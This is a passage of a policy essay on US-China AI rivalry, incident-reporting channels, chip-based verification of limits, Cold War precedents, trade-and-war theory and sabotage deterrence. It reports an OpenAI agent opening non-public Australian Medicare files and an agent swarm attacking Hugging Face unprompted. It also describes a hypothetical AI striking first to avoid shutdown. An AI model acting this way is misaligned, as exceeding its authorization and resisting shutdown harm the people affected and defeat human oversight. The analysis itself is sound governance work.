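Rivalry between two blocs is only one reason why tests and standards differ. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites collections of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations. It also notes that the EU has a detailed AI law, while the United States has no federal law on systems such as language models. Companies that operate across borders already struggle to tell which rules apply to them. It would help to have what the paper calls regulatory interoperability, where rules overlap enough for the same test or certificate to count in several countries. If close allies such as the EU and the United States have not managed this, differences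 between American and Chinese rules cannot all be due to their rivalry.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led paper from the World Internet Conference, puts more of the blame on trade controls. Zeng Yi, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at a safety institute in Beijing, led it with Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The paper begins with ordinary causes of fragmentation, such as countries' different levels of development and different priorities, then says that "some countries" are seeking strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades. It argues that these measures have not kept AI from spreading, but that the zero-sum thinking behind them has made countries less able and less willing to work together on safety. As a remedy, it proposes a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations.

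Contributors included staff from several Chinese companies and state-linked institutes, and the account fits Beijing's position. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service. The argument about willingness is plausible, since a government under sanctions has less reason to be open with the government imposing them. But China also restricts mineral exports and has drafted controls on AI models, which gives other countries the same reason for caution.

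Joining a coalition has not stopped governments from talking to the other side. The Standard reports that Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. Australia and China could use the dialogue to share a good deal about testing, but little about the most advanced models, which American and Chinese companies build.

### Who would warn whom

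Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They match closely, except for Washington's use of "super intelligence". In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither passage defines an incident.

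The United States and China had already held one session that month, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. The session was part of their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Linking the AI talks to trade gives them regular meetings and senior officials, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

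Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

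A low reporting threshold would make each government disclose many small failures and reveal its developers' weaknesses, while a high one would let it keep quiet about the near misses from which others might learn most. Distrust makes choosing a threshold harder, because a government that receives a warning about a runaway AI system may suspect a cover story for an attack. Separate supply chains make a flaw in an American model less likely to cause trouble in a country that runs only Chinese ones, but Chinese experts who have never worked with the model would also find the warning harder to interpret.

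A warning channel between governments can't work if nobody has told the sending government about the incident, as a case involving the United States and Australia shows. The two countries are military allies and founding members of both Pax Silica and the network of safety institutes. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September.

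OpenAI took at least a month to discover what its own agent had done, and no treaty could have made Washington report something the company did not know. Between ten days and nearly six weeks then passed before Australia heard. A duty to report could have shortened this second delay, but the Pax Silica declarations do not require a company in one member state to tell another member's government about an incident. California's SB 53 does require reports of serious incidents, but to state officials.

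One incident can't show how often such delays happen, and the company may have needed some of the time to establish the facts. But if a friendly government can wait weeks for news about its citizens' medical files, Beijing can hardly expect prompt news of a failure that would embarrass an American company or reveal a military capability, and Washington can hardly expect prompt news of a similar failure in China. For the US-China channel to be useful, each government would first have to require its own developers to report to it quickly.

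### What the Shenzhen meetings added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit. The summit's only joint text on security does not cover AI. Its four points are on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

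The most specific result on AI is an oral agreement. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which is more general. In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control.

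Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. The new understanding covers far more weapons but is much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds might meet one government's definition but not the other's.

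Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, a real change in his rhetoric after he had long argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. That same week, his Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. An economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks Trump has less room to deliver on his promises because his party had just lost both chambers of Congress.

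| Arrangement | What governments have announced | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes, since 2024 | Joint research and testing, without China | Members have carried out joint tests |
| US-China AI dialogue | A first session in September 2026 and another on 27 November | One session held; unclear whether the next took place |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | No public procedure, staff or threshold |
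| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects one | None in public |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent's account of a conversation | No joint text and no monitoring |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks of 20 November | No details |

The date of the second session comes from United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, which reported in November that preparations were under way. The channel is a few months old, and governments often settle technical procedures in private, so a lack of public detail doesn't prove failure. A test message, a named office on each side or an agreed list of reportable incidents would be good evidence of progress.

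### Checking that limits hold

An agreement to limit AI development would be worth little if neither side could tell whether the other was keeping it. Barnett describes how they might check. States would agree to limit the computing power used to train any model, and gather all but small groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Factories would send new chips only to those sites. Devices or software would confirm that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training, ideally without revealing what else was running on them. If states didn't trust these tools, they could let inspectors see everything the chips were running, or disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they had no power.

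Concentrated supply would make an agreement much easier to monitor. A few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machines, so inspectors would have few places to watch. A bloc that kept this production among its members could help by making monitoring a condition of every sale. The American rule of November 2026 already provides some monitoring, since it requires suppliers to find out which companies are using the chips. The US government wrote the rule to enforce a ban, but the records would also be useful for supporting an agreement.

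Separation also undermines this advantage over time. As long as China buys foreign chips and machines, foreign suppliers have some idea of how many it has. A complete Chinese supply chain would remove that information. It would not have to be large to matter. Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000, and even the lowest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 falls between those figures. Export controls also lead to smuggling, and smuggled chips leave no records for inspectors to follow. A government that expects a ban may also stockpile chips.

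Time also matters because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, a training run of the same length a year from now would need about 33,000 chips at the low estimate and about 1,700 at the high one.

| | Threefold yearly improvement | Sixtyfold yearly improvement |
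|---|---|---|
| After one year | 33,000 chips | 1,700 chips |
| After two years | 11,000 chips | 28 chips |
| After three years | 3,700 chips | Less than one chip |

The range is too wide for a forecast, and the fastest rate may not last. But even at the slow rate, inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips within a few years. Barnett therefore expects a lasting agreement to also need limits on some AI research, which would be harder to verify than limits on chips. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them about their work, but neither government seems likely to give its rival such access under present conditions.

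### What the Cold War allowed

Rival economic blocs can still cooperate on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements to prevent accidents, even though they traded very little and the United States and its allies ran joint export controls against the Soviet bloc for four decades.

The best-known Cold War channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which operators tested every hour. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help the *Liberty*, a US ship under attack, so that Moscow would not mistake their purpose. A 1971 agreement went further and required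 each side to tell the other immediately about a nuclear accident that might start a war. That agreement is the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, and it at least described the kind of event that required a message.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 followed a series of collisions and near misses between American and Soviet warships. It barred crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges, and required them to signal their manoeuvres. It did not limit the number of ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were very poor.

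Sharing a safety technology was harder. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone without the code from arming them. Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. The United States kept the engineering details secret because they could have revealed how American warheads worked or how to defeat the locks. The Soviets could still use the idea to build their own locks, without trusting an American device.

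The US-Soviet hotline and naval rules had a lot in common. Both governments feared the same accident, and the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how it could happen. Each government commanded its own missiles and ships, so its promise was enough to change what its forces did. Both crews knew when their ships had collided. Neither arrangement required anyone to reveal how a weapon worked.

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects practical cooperation on AI standards or transparency to continue alongside strategic rivalry. He relies on research from 2020 about the European Union and Russia, which kept trading energy while their political relations were in crisis. The same research suggests that practical cooperation rarely improves the wider relationship, and that leaders can deliberately cut it off, for example through sanctions. Most of the EU's gas trade with Russia ended after the full-scale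 invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which supports that warning.

AI differs from the Cold War cases in ways that mostly make cooperation harder. Companies build and run the leading systems, so a government may not know about an accident, as the Medicare case shows. A break-in by an AI agent leaves no physical damage, unlike a collision between ships, and the victim may not be able to tell whether a state ordered it. The training that makes a model safe also changes what it can do, whereas the lock on a nuclear weapon is a separate part. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is computing.

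Some conditions are better now than during the Cold War. American and Chinese researchers still read each other's work, the two economies still trade on a large scale, and the presidents met three times in 2026. The Cold War record suggests that economic separation alone would not prevent a hotline or simple rules of conduct, which are also the arrangements that leak the least information. It gives much less reason to expect that hostile blocs would share research on their most advanced models or open their data centres to inspectors. The Cold War hotline came only after a crisis had frightened both governments, 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and AI may not allow as much time.

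## Whether economic separation makes war more likely

A war between the United States and China could kill millions even if every AI system stayed under human control. Cutting trade between them might make war more likely because each would have less to lose, or it might reduce the risk by making each less afraid. Both ideas have some historical support. AI adds the worry that one side will soon be too strong to resist.

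### Three theories of trade and war

Liberal theorists hold that trade discourages war because war would destroy the trade. Realists, who think states care above all about their own security, reply that a state relying on foreign supplies is vulnerable and may seize resources and markets so that nobody can cut it off. The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to settle the dispute in *Economic Interdependence and War*, which Snyder (2015) reviewed in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. Copeland argued that the trade a state expects in future matters more than the trade it has now. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to stay at peace, but one that depends on trade and expects to lose it may fight while it still can.

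The theories lead to different predictions about two economies that are separating. If the liberals are right, each loss of trade between them removes a reason for peace. On the realist view, two self-sufficient blocs would have little need to seize anything from each other, so separation could make both safer once it was complete. Copeland's theory implies that the greatest danger comes before then, when a state still needs supplies it expects to lose.

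### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Britain and Germany were among each other's biggest trading partners in 1914 but still went to war. Defenders of the liberal theory answer that the fighting began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose tariff war had begun in 1906, and that alliances then drew in the great trading powers. This supports a weaker form of the theory, in which trade may discourage a state from attacking its partner without keeping it out of a war that another state starts.

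Realists can point out that Germany imported food and raw materials that the British navy could stop. But German leaders took a risk that brought on such a blockade, which is odd if they mainly feared losing imports. On Copeland's reading, they worried about their future access to markets and resources. The German chancellor's office did draft a plan for a central European economic union under German leadership, but only in September 1914, after the war had begun. The evidence of military fear is better. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, the chief of the general staff told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight first. Fear of decline therefore fits the events of 1914 better than any theory about trade alone does.

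Japan before 1941 is a stronger case for Copeland. It bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil shipments. Japan's oil reserves would have lasted perhaps two years. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect its planned conquest of South-East Asia, including the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

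All three theories can explain this. Japan had lost the trade that made peace worthwhile, it needed oil that it could take by force, and it expected no further trade with America. The timing best fits Copeland's theory, because Japan had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States. Responsible Statecraft reports his view that Japan tried hard to make peace with the United States until the embargo drove its leaders to a desperate attempt at survival. That view is too kind to Japan, which had been fighting a war of conquest in China since 1937 and might have regained its oil by withdrawing. The embargo made a wider war more likely, but it was a response to Japanese expansion.

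Copeland found that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of the 40 periods he studied. The count doesn't measure how often interdependence led to war, because he also credits hopes of trade with making governments more conciliatory. Law & Liberty's *How should we assess the democratic way of war on Memorial Day?* gives his example of this, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, and describes his "trade security spiral", in which a state uses its power to protect its supplies and other states see this as aggression. The cycle of controls on chips and minerals since 2022 looks similar, though it has not involved force.

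China's position resembles Japan's in 1941 in that a rival has cut it off from something it badly wants, in this case advanced chips. But Japan's navy could not operate for long without oil, whereas the chips China has already installed will keep working for years. Most weapons also use older kinds of chip that China can make itself. Losing advanced chips therefore threatens China's future growth more than its present ability to fight, so its leaders have time that Japan's thought they lacked. They would feel more desperate if they came to believe that the most advanced AI would decide the outcome of the rivalry.

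### Why a state might attack before it declines

War is hard to explain if states are rational, because it destroys things they could have shared. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 answer. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville, both would be better off if Weakville handed over 80 percent of the spoils without a fight. The deal can fail because each side has reason to hide or exaggerate its strength, so they disagree about who would win. It can also fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it, which Fearon called a commitment problem.

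Commitment problems can lead to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Trade can make such a war less attractive. In a hypothetical example, two evenly matched states dispute something worth 1. If one of them goes to war now, it can expect to win half but lose 0.15 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.35. It also expects its rival to grow so strong that its own share under peace will fall to 0.2. If trade is worth another 0.25, peace is worth 0.45 and the state waits, but if trade is worth only 0.05, peace is worth 0.25 and the state attacks.

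The rival could promise a larger share in return for peace, and both sides would gain if it kept that promise. But once the rival was stronger, nothing would force it to do so.

The same terms apply to expected trade. Suppose trade is worth 0.25 but might end. Peace is better than war only if the state thinks trade has more than a 60 percent chance of continuing, because at 60 percent peace is worth 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35, the same as war. This is a reason to doubt that the present truce between Washington and Beijing does much for peace. A pause that expires in January 2027 keeps some goods moving but gives neither government much confidence that trade will continue over the following year.

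The example assumes that the state knows how far its share will fall, that a war would settle the dispute for good and end all trade, and that a single leader measures all gains and losses on the same scale. It also treats trade and the rival's growth as separate, although trade can help the rival grow. Suppose that cutting trade to 0.05 slowed the rival enough to leave the state with a share of 0.35 instead of 0.2. Peace would then be worth 0.40, and the state would wait. American supporters of chip controls could make this argument. But the same controls lower what China expects from peace, so they can make the United States less likely to start a war and China more likely to start one.

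Preventive war also can't explain every attack. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe that standard models expect rising states to stay at peace because they gain by waiting, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they fought the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs criticise earlier work for taking economic growth as given when it depends on the international economy. China has been rising for decades, so the standard models predict that it will be patient. If its leaders decided that other states could stop that rise, they might start to reason like the leaders of a declining power.

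### How AI could give a state reason to strike first

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence:

- **Being overtaken.** At most one country can win, and the United States might start a race that it then loses.
- **War.** A race could make the balance of power uncertain, raise fears that it is shifting, and encourage states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons.
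- **Loss of control.** A superintelligent system could pursue goals that harm people without any hostility towards them, for example by using up resources that they need.

Racing harder may make a government less likely to be overtaken, but it makes the other two dangers worse. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. The least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. People and an AI system might also face a security dilemma, in which people want to shut the system down before it grows too strong and the system acts first to prevent this.

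The danger of war depends heavily on whether leaders expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. A state with that much power could break any earlier promise, so its rivals would face the most extreme form of the commitment problem. The table adds a decisive advantage to the invented example, along with the heavier losses from fighting a nuclear power.

| Situation | Value of war now | Value of peace | Better choice |
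|---|---|---|---|
| Little trade, war costs 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | War |
| Little trade, war costs 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | Peace |
| Little trade, war costs 0.40, rival will dominate completely | 0.10 | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | War |
| Little trade, war costs 0.60, rival will dominate completely | −0.10 | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | Peace |

Even a state that expects its rival to dominate it will not attack if war would be damaging enough. More trade would do less than usual to prevent war in the third row, because a dominant state could also dictate the terms of trade.

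Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent and expected governments to be sceptical too. Another thought that advanced AI would mostly look like a harmless commercial product, so rivals would see its military uses grow slowly and never find a moment to act. These are personal guesses, but a government that shared the commenters' view would have no reason to start a war over AI.

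Rivals find it harder to reach any bargain because neither can tell from outside how capable the other's models are. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. Both sides could then expect to win. Fearon argues nearly the opposite, that commanders who suspect hidden sabotage will have less confidence in any complex attack. Secret hacking therefore encourages war unless leaders suspect it, in which case it discourages war. More openness might not help, because a state that learned how far ahead its rival was could become more afraid.

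There are good reasons to doubt that a government would start a war to stop an AI project. Superintelligence doesn't yet exist, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Attacking a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing would also be extremely risky. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and how the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, even though both targets were much weaker than the United States. But the American government risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

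China might also not want to stop American AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies reach artificial general intelligence first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. China's emphasis on spreading AI through industry fits that strategy. Mueller also argues that a decision to attack depends on how bad the alternative looks, as it did for Japan in 1941. A rival that expected a tolerable future under American leadership in AI would have less reason to strike. Continued trade could be part of that future if Washington made the benefits depend on good behaviour and Beijing believed they would last.

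### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that AI could give any state a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States, 2 percent as many as China, and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that AI had made enormously rich would face the same danger if it invaded a nuclear power.

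To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block every one that the enemy fired back. The attacker would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, in an operation nobody could rehearse. If the attack had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, it would destroy them all only 13 percent of the time. Even with a 99.9 percent chance, at least one target would survive 18 percent of the time.

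The defender could also make the task harder by adding decoys, putting missile submarines in large inland lakes, or smuggling small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country, where no missile shield would stop them. Fearon points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, as evidence that states already look for ways around missile defences. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders, but thinks such powers are fanciful.

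Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident. They list possible "superweapons", including sensors that reveal every submarine and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Neither reply resolves the practical difficulties Fearon describes, though nobody can rule out a future invention that would.

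Leaders' fears about AI may affect the risk of war more than what AI can actually do. A state that wrongly believed its weapons were vulnerable might fire them early in a crisis. Fearon accepts that such mutual fear is a danger, and thinks it more likely than a planned first strike. He also expects states to respond to better AI with new weapons and riskier ways of controlling them. His argument is a strong reason not to panic about coming second in AI development, but it doesn't cover the danger that a rival loses control of its own AI. He says he has no considered view on that danger.

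### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. An AI race therefore adds to a dispute that could lead to war anyway.

Chip controls may have reduced what China would lose by attacking Taiwan. Before the controls, Chinese companies could order advanced AI chips from Taiwanese factories, so a war that wrecked those factories would have hurt China's AI industry as well as America's. China has now lost much of that supply, so the damage would fall mainly on the United States and its partners. A government that cared most about its relative position in AI might even welcome that damage. In the invented example, if the loss of Taiwanese chips accounted for 0.03 of the 0.15 lost in a war, cutting off those chips beforehand would raise the value of war from 0.35 to 0.38.

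That increase would change the decision only for a state already close to attacking, and China's other reasons not to attack are probably much stronger. An invasion could fail, bring sanctions, stop China's seaborne trade and lead to nuclear war with the United States. China also still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan. The Communist Party's claim to the island dates from 1949, long before Taiwan made chips, so access to them is unlikely to determine whether China invades. If the controls weaken China's armed forces, as Washington intended, they also reduce China's chance of winning.

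The realist motive for war, seizing supplies, is weak here too. An invader can pump oil from a captured field once it has repaired the wells, but a chip factory needs skilled engineers willing to work and a steady flow of foreign parts, materials and software, so China probably couldn't run the factories it captured.

Chinese pressure on Taiwan seems more plausible than an invasion. Rhodium Group warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Mineral exports have so far given Beijing a less risky form of leverage, but it may look elsewhere if that leverage weakens.

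Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to build more advanced chips at home, which would limit the damage from a war over Taiwan. But if the United States no longer needed Taiwanese chips, it might be less willing to defend the island, and China might be more likely to attack if it recognized this.

AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. If both sides had the same AI, he would expect it to favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves when they advance, especially when they cross a strait.

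### Whether the threat of sabotage could keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's AI could stop a race without causing a war. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to sabotage a project that could dominate or endanger them. They add that a state that foresaw this would not start one. The sabotage could become more severe in stages:

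1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt its training data or its model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles destroy the same targets.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state couldn't easily protect its data centres from attack. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they recommend that states agree on what each stage of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks ordinary AI services by mistake.

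They also claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats a threat of sabotage as a possible default, and cites cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Those cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but they are weaker evidence about the United States and China, since none of the targets could have retaliated with a large nuclear attack. Deterrence also requires the target to know about the threat in advance, and secret sabotage gives no such warning.

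*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a state needs to stop only the leading project, which may use a few very large sites. That reply is more convincing for a single state project than for the present American industry, where several companies are close to the frontier.

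Retaliation in kind might not deter sabotage either. A state that was losing the race could accept damage to its own AI projects if it did more damage to the leading state's, so Mueller argues that the leading state would have to threaten something worse. The leading state might also not know who was behind a subtle attack. If it blamed the wrong state, or answered a cyberattack with missiles, it could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

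*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing. Separation makes both harder, because if each country uses its own chips and software and keeps foreigners out of its laboratories, the other has fewer ways to spy or interfere quietly. Allies can also give a bloc spare data centres, so that disabling one site achieves less and an attack may bring another country into the war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if secret sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. A government that feared a rival's breakthrough would then have to either accept it or start a war.

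## The argument that an allied bloc with a lead is safer

Some people think the United States and its allies should get far enough ahead in AI that no rival's breakthrough could threaten them. Many of them accept that racing is dangerous, but argue that the danger is smallest when the most careful developers lead, have time to slow down, and answer to democratic governments.

### What its supporters propose

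Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would build up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a military made stronger by AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

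Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case the same year in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supplies to beat China. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that if AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal in which China accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence and common safety rules, and the United States shared the peaceful benefits and stayed out of China's affairs. Aschenbrenner would ask less of China than Amodei, who would press autocracies to change their form of government.

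Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that is said to manage more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, so he stands to profit from the construction he recommended, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Amodei has changed his position on slowing AI development. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and thought only "a slight moderation" was possible. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable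 swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and companies govern the pace together, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

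### Why a lead might help

Amodei's main safety argument, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that if chip controls hold China back for a few years, democracies can "spend" that "buffer" on building AI more carefully. The race models support him in part, since a longer lead lets the leader take more care if hostility does not grow as fast as the lead. He also thinks the time would be more useful now than when people first called for a pause in 2023. The AI models of that period could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so Amodei says studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

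A lead could also keep dangerous abilities from spreading. If only a few companies have a model that can break into power networks, they can warn the operators and help them fix the weaknesses before criminals get the same ability. A bloc that held most of the world's advanced chips could also negotiate with China on behalf of its members, so an agreement would need two parties instead of a dozen.

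The argument about authoritarian rule applies even if AI never escapes human control. Today's autocrats need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit by running drone armies and reading everyone's communications. A government with much better AI than anyone else could use the same tools against other countries. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter it. He also thinks a balance of power between AI-armed states would be a poor outcome, since each could still repress its own people.

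These aims need leads of very different lengths.

| Aim | Lead it needs |
|---|---|
| Avoid domination by a rival | Little or none, if both sides can defend themselves |
| Repair weaknesses before others can exploit them | Some months |
| Do much more safety research before AI becomes critically dangerous | A year or two, the extra time Amodei hopes for |
| Make a rival accept the leader's terms | Long enough that the rival gives up hope of catching up |

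Someone who sees Chinese domination as a danger therefore need not support an attempt at American domination. Bloc supporters often move from the first view to the second without saying so, because they expect self-improving AI to turn any small lead into a large one, in which case rough parity could not last. If they are wrong about that, parity might be enough to prevent Chinese domination.

### Whether the lead can last

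The best measurements of 2026 put American AI companies months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts open models about four months behind the frontier in general ability. That figure covers models from any country that anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute puts two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Because it tested one dangerous skill in two models, its result is a better guide to how soon a hacking ability becomes available to everyone than to Chinese AI in general.

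ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China as a whole is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, use the same data and training exercises at lower cost, and skip methods the leaders have shown to be wasteful. They also learn from published research, spies and gossip.

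All of these figures may understate the gap. American companies test their newest models for some time before releasing them, so comparing public models can make their lead look shorter than it is. A model trained on another model's answers may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. But all the estimates are well below Trump's claim of a year or more, and even further below the several years of safety that people sometimes imagine.

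The length of a lead limits how much the leader can delay before a rival catches up. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its usual speed, while its rival continues at the leader's old pace. The rival catches up after L / (1 − v) months, by which time the leader has given up L months of progress. With a 6-month lead, for example, the leader could stop for 6 months or run at half speed for 12.

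On ChinaTalk's figures, L is between 6 and 14 months. The low end assumes that China could still catch up as quickly as ever by copying American models, and the high end assumes that copying no longer helped. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Even 14 months would cover only the shorter end of that range, and the United States would have no lead left when the time ran out.

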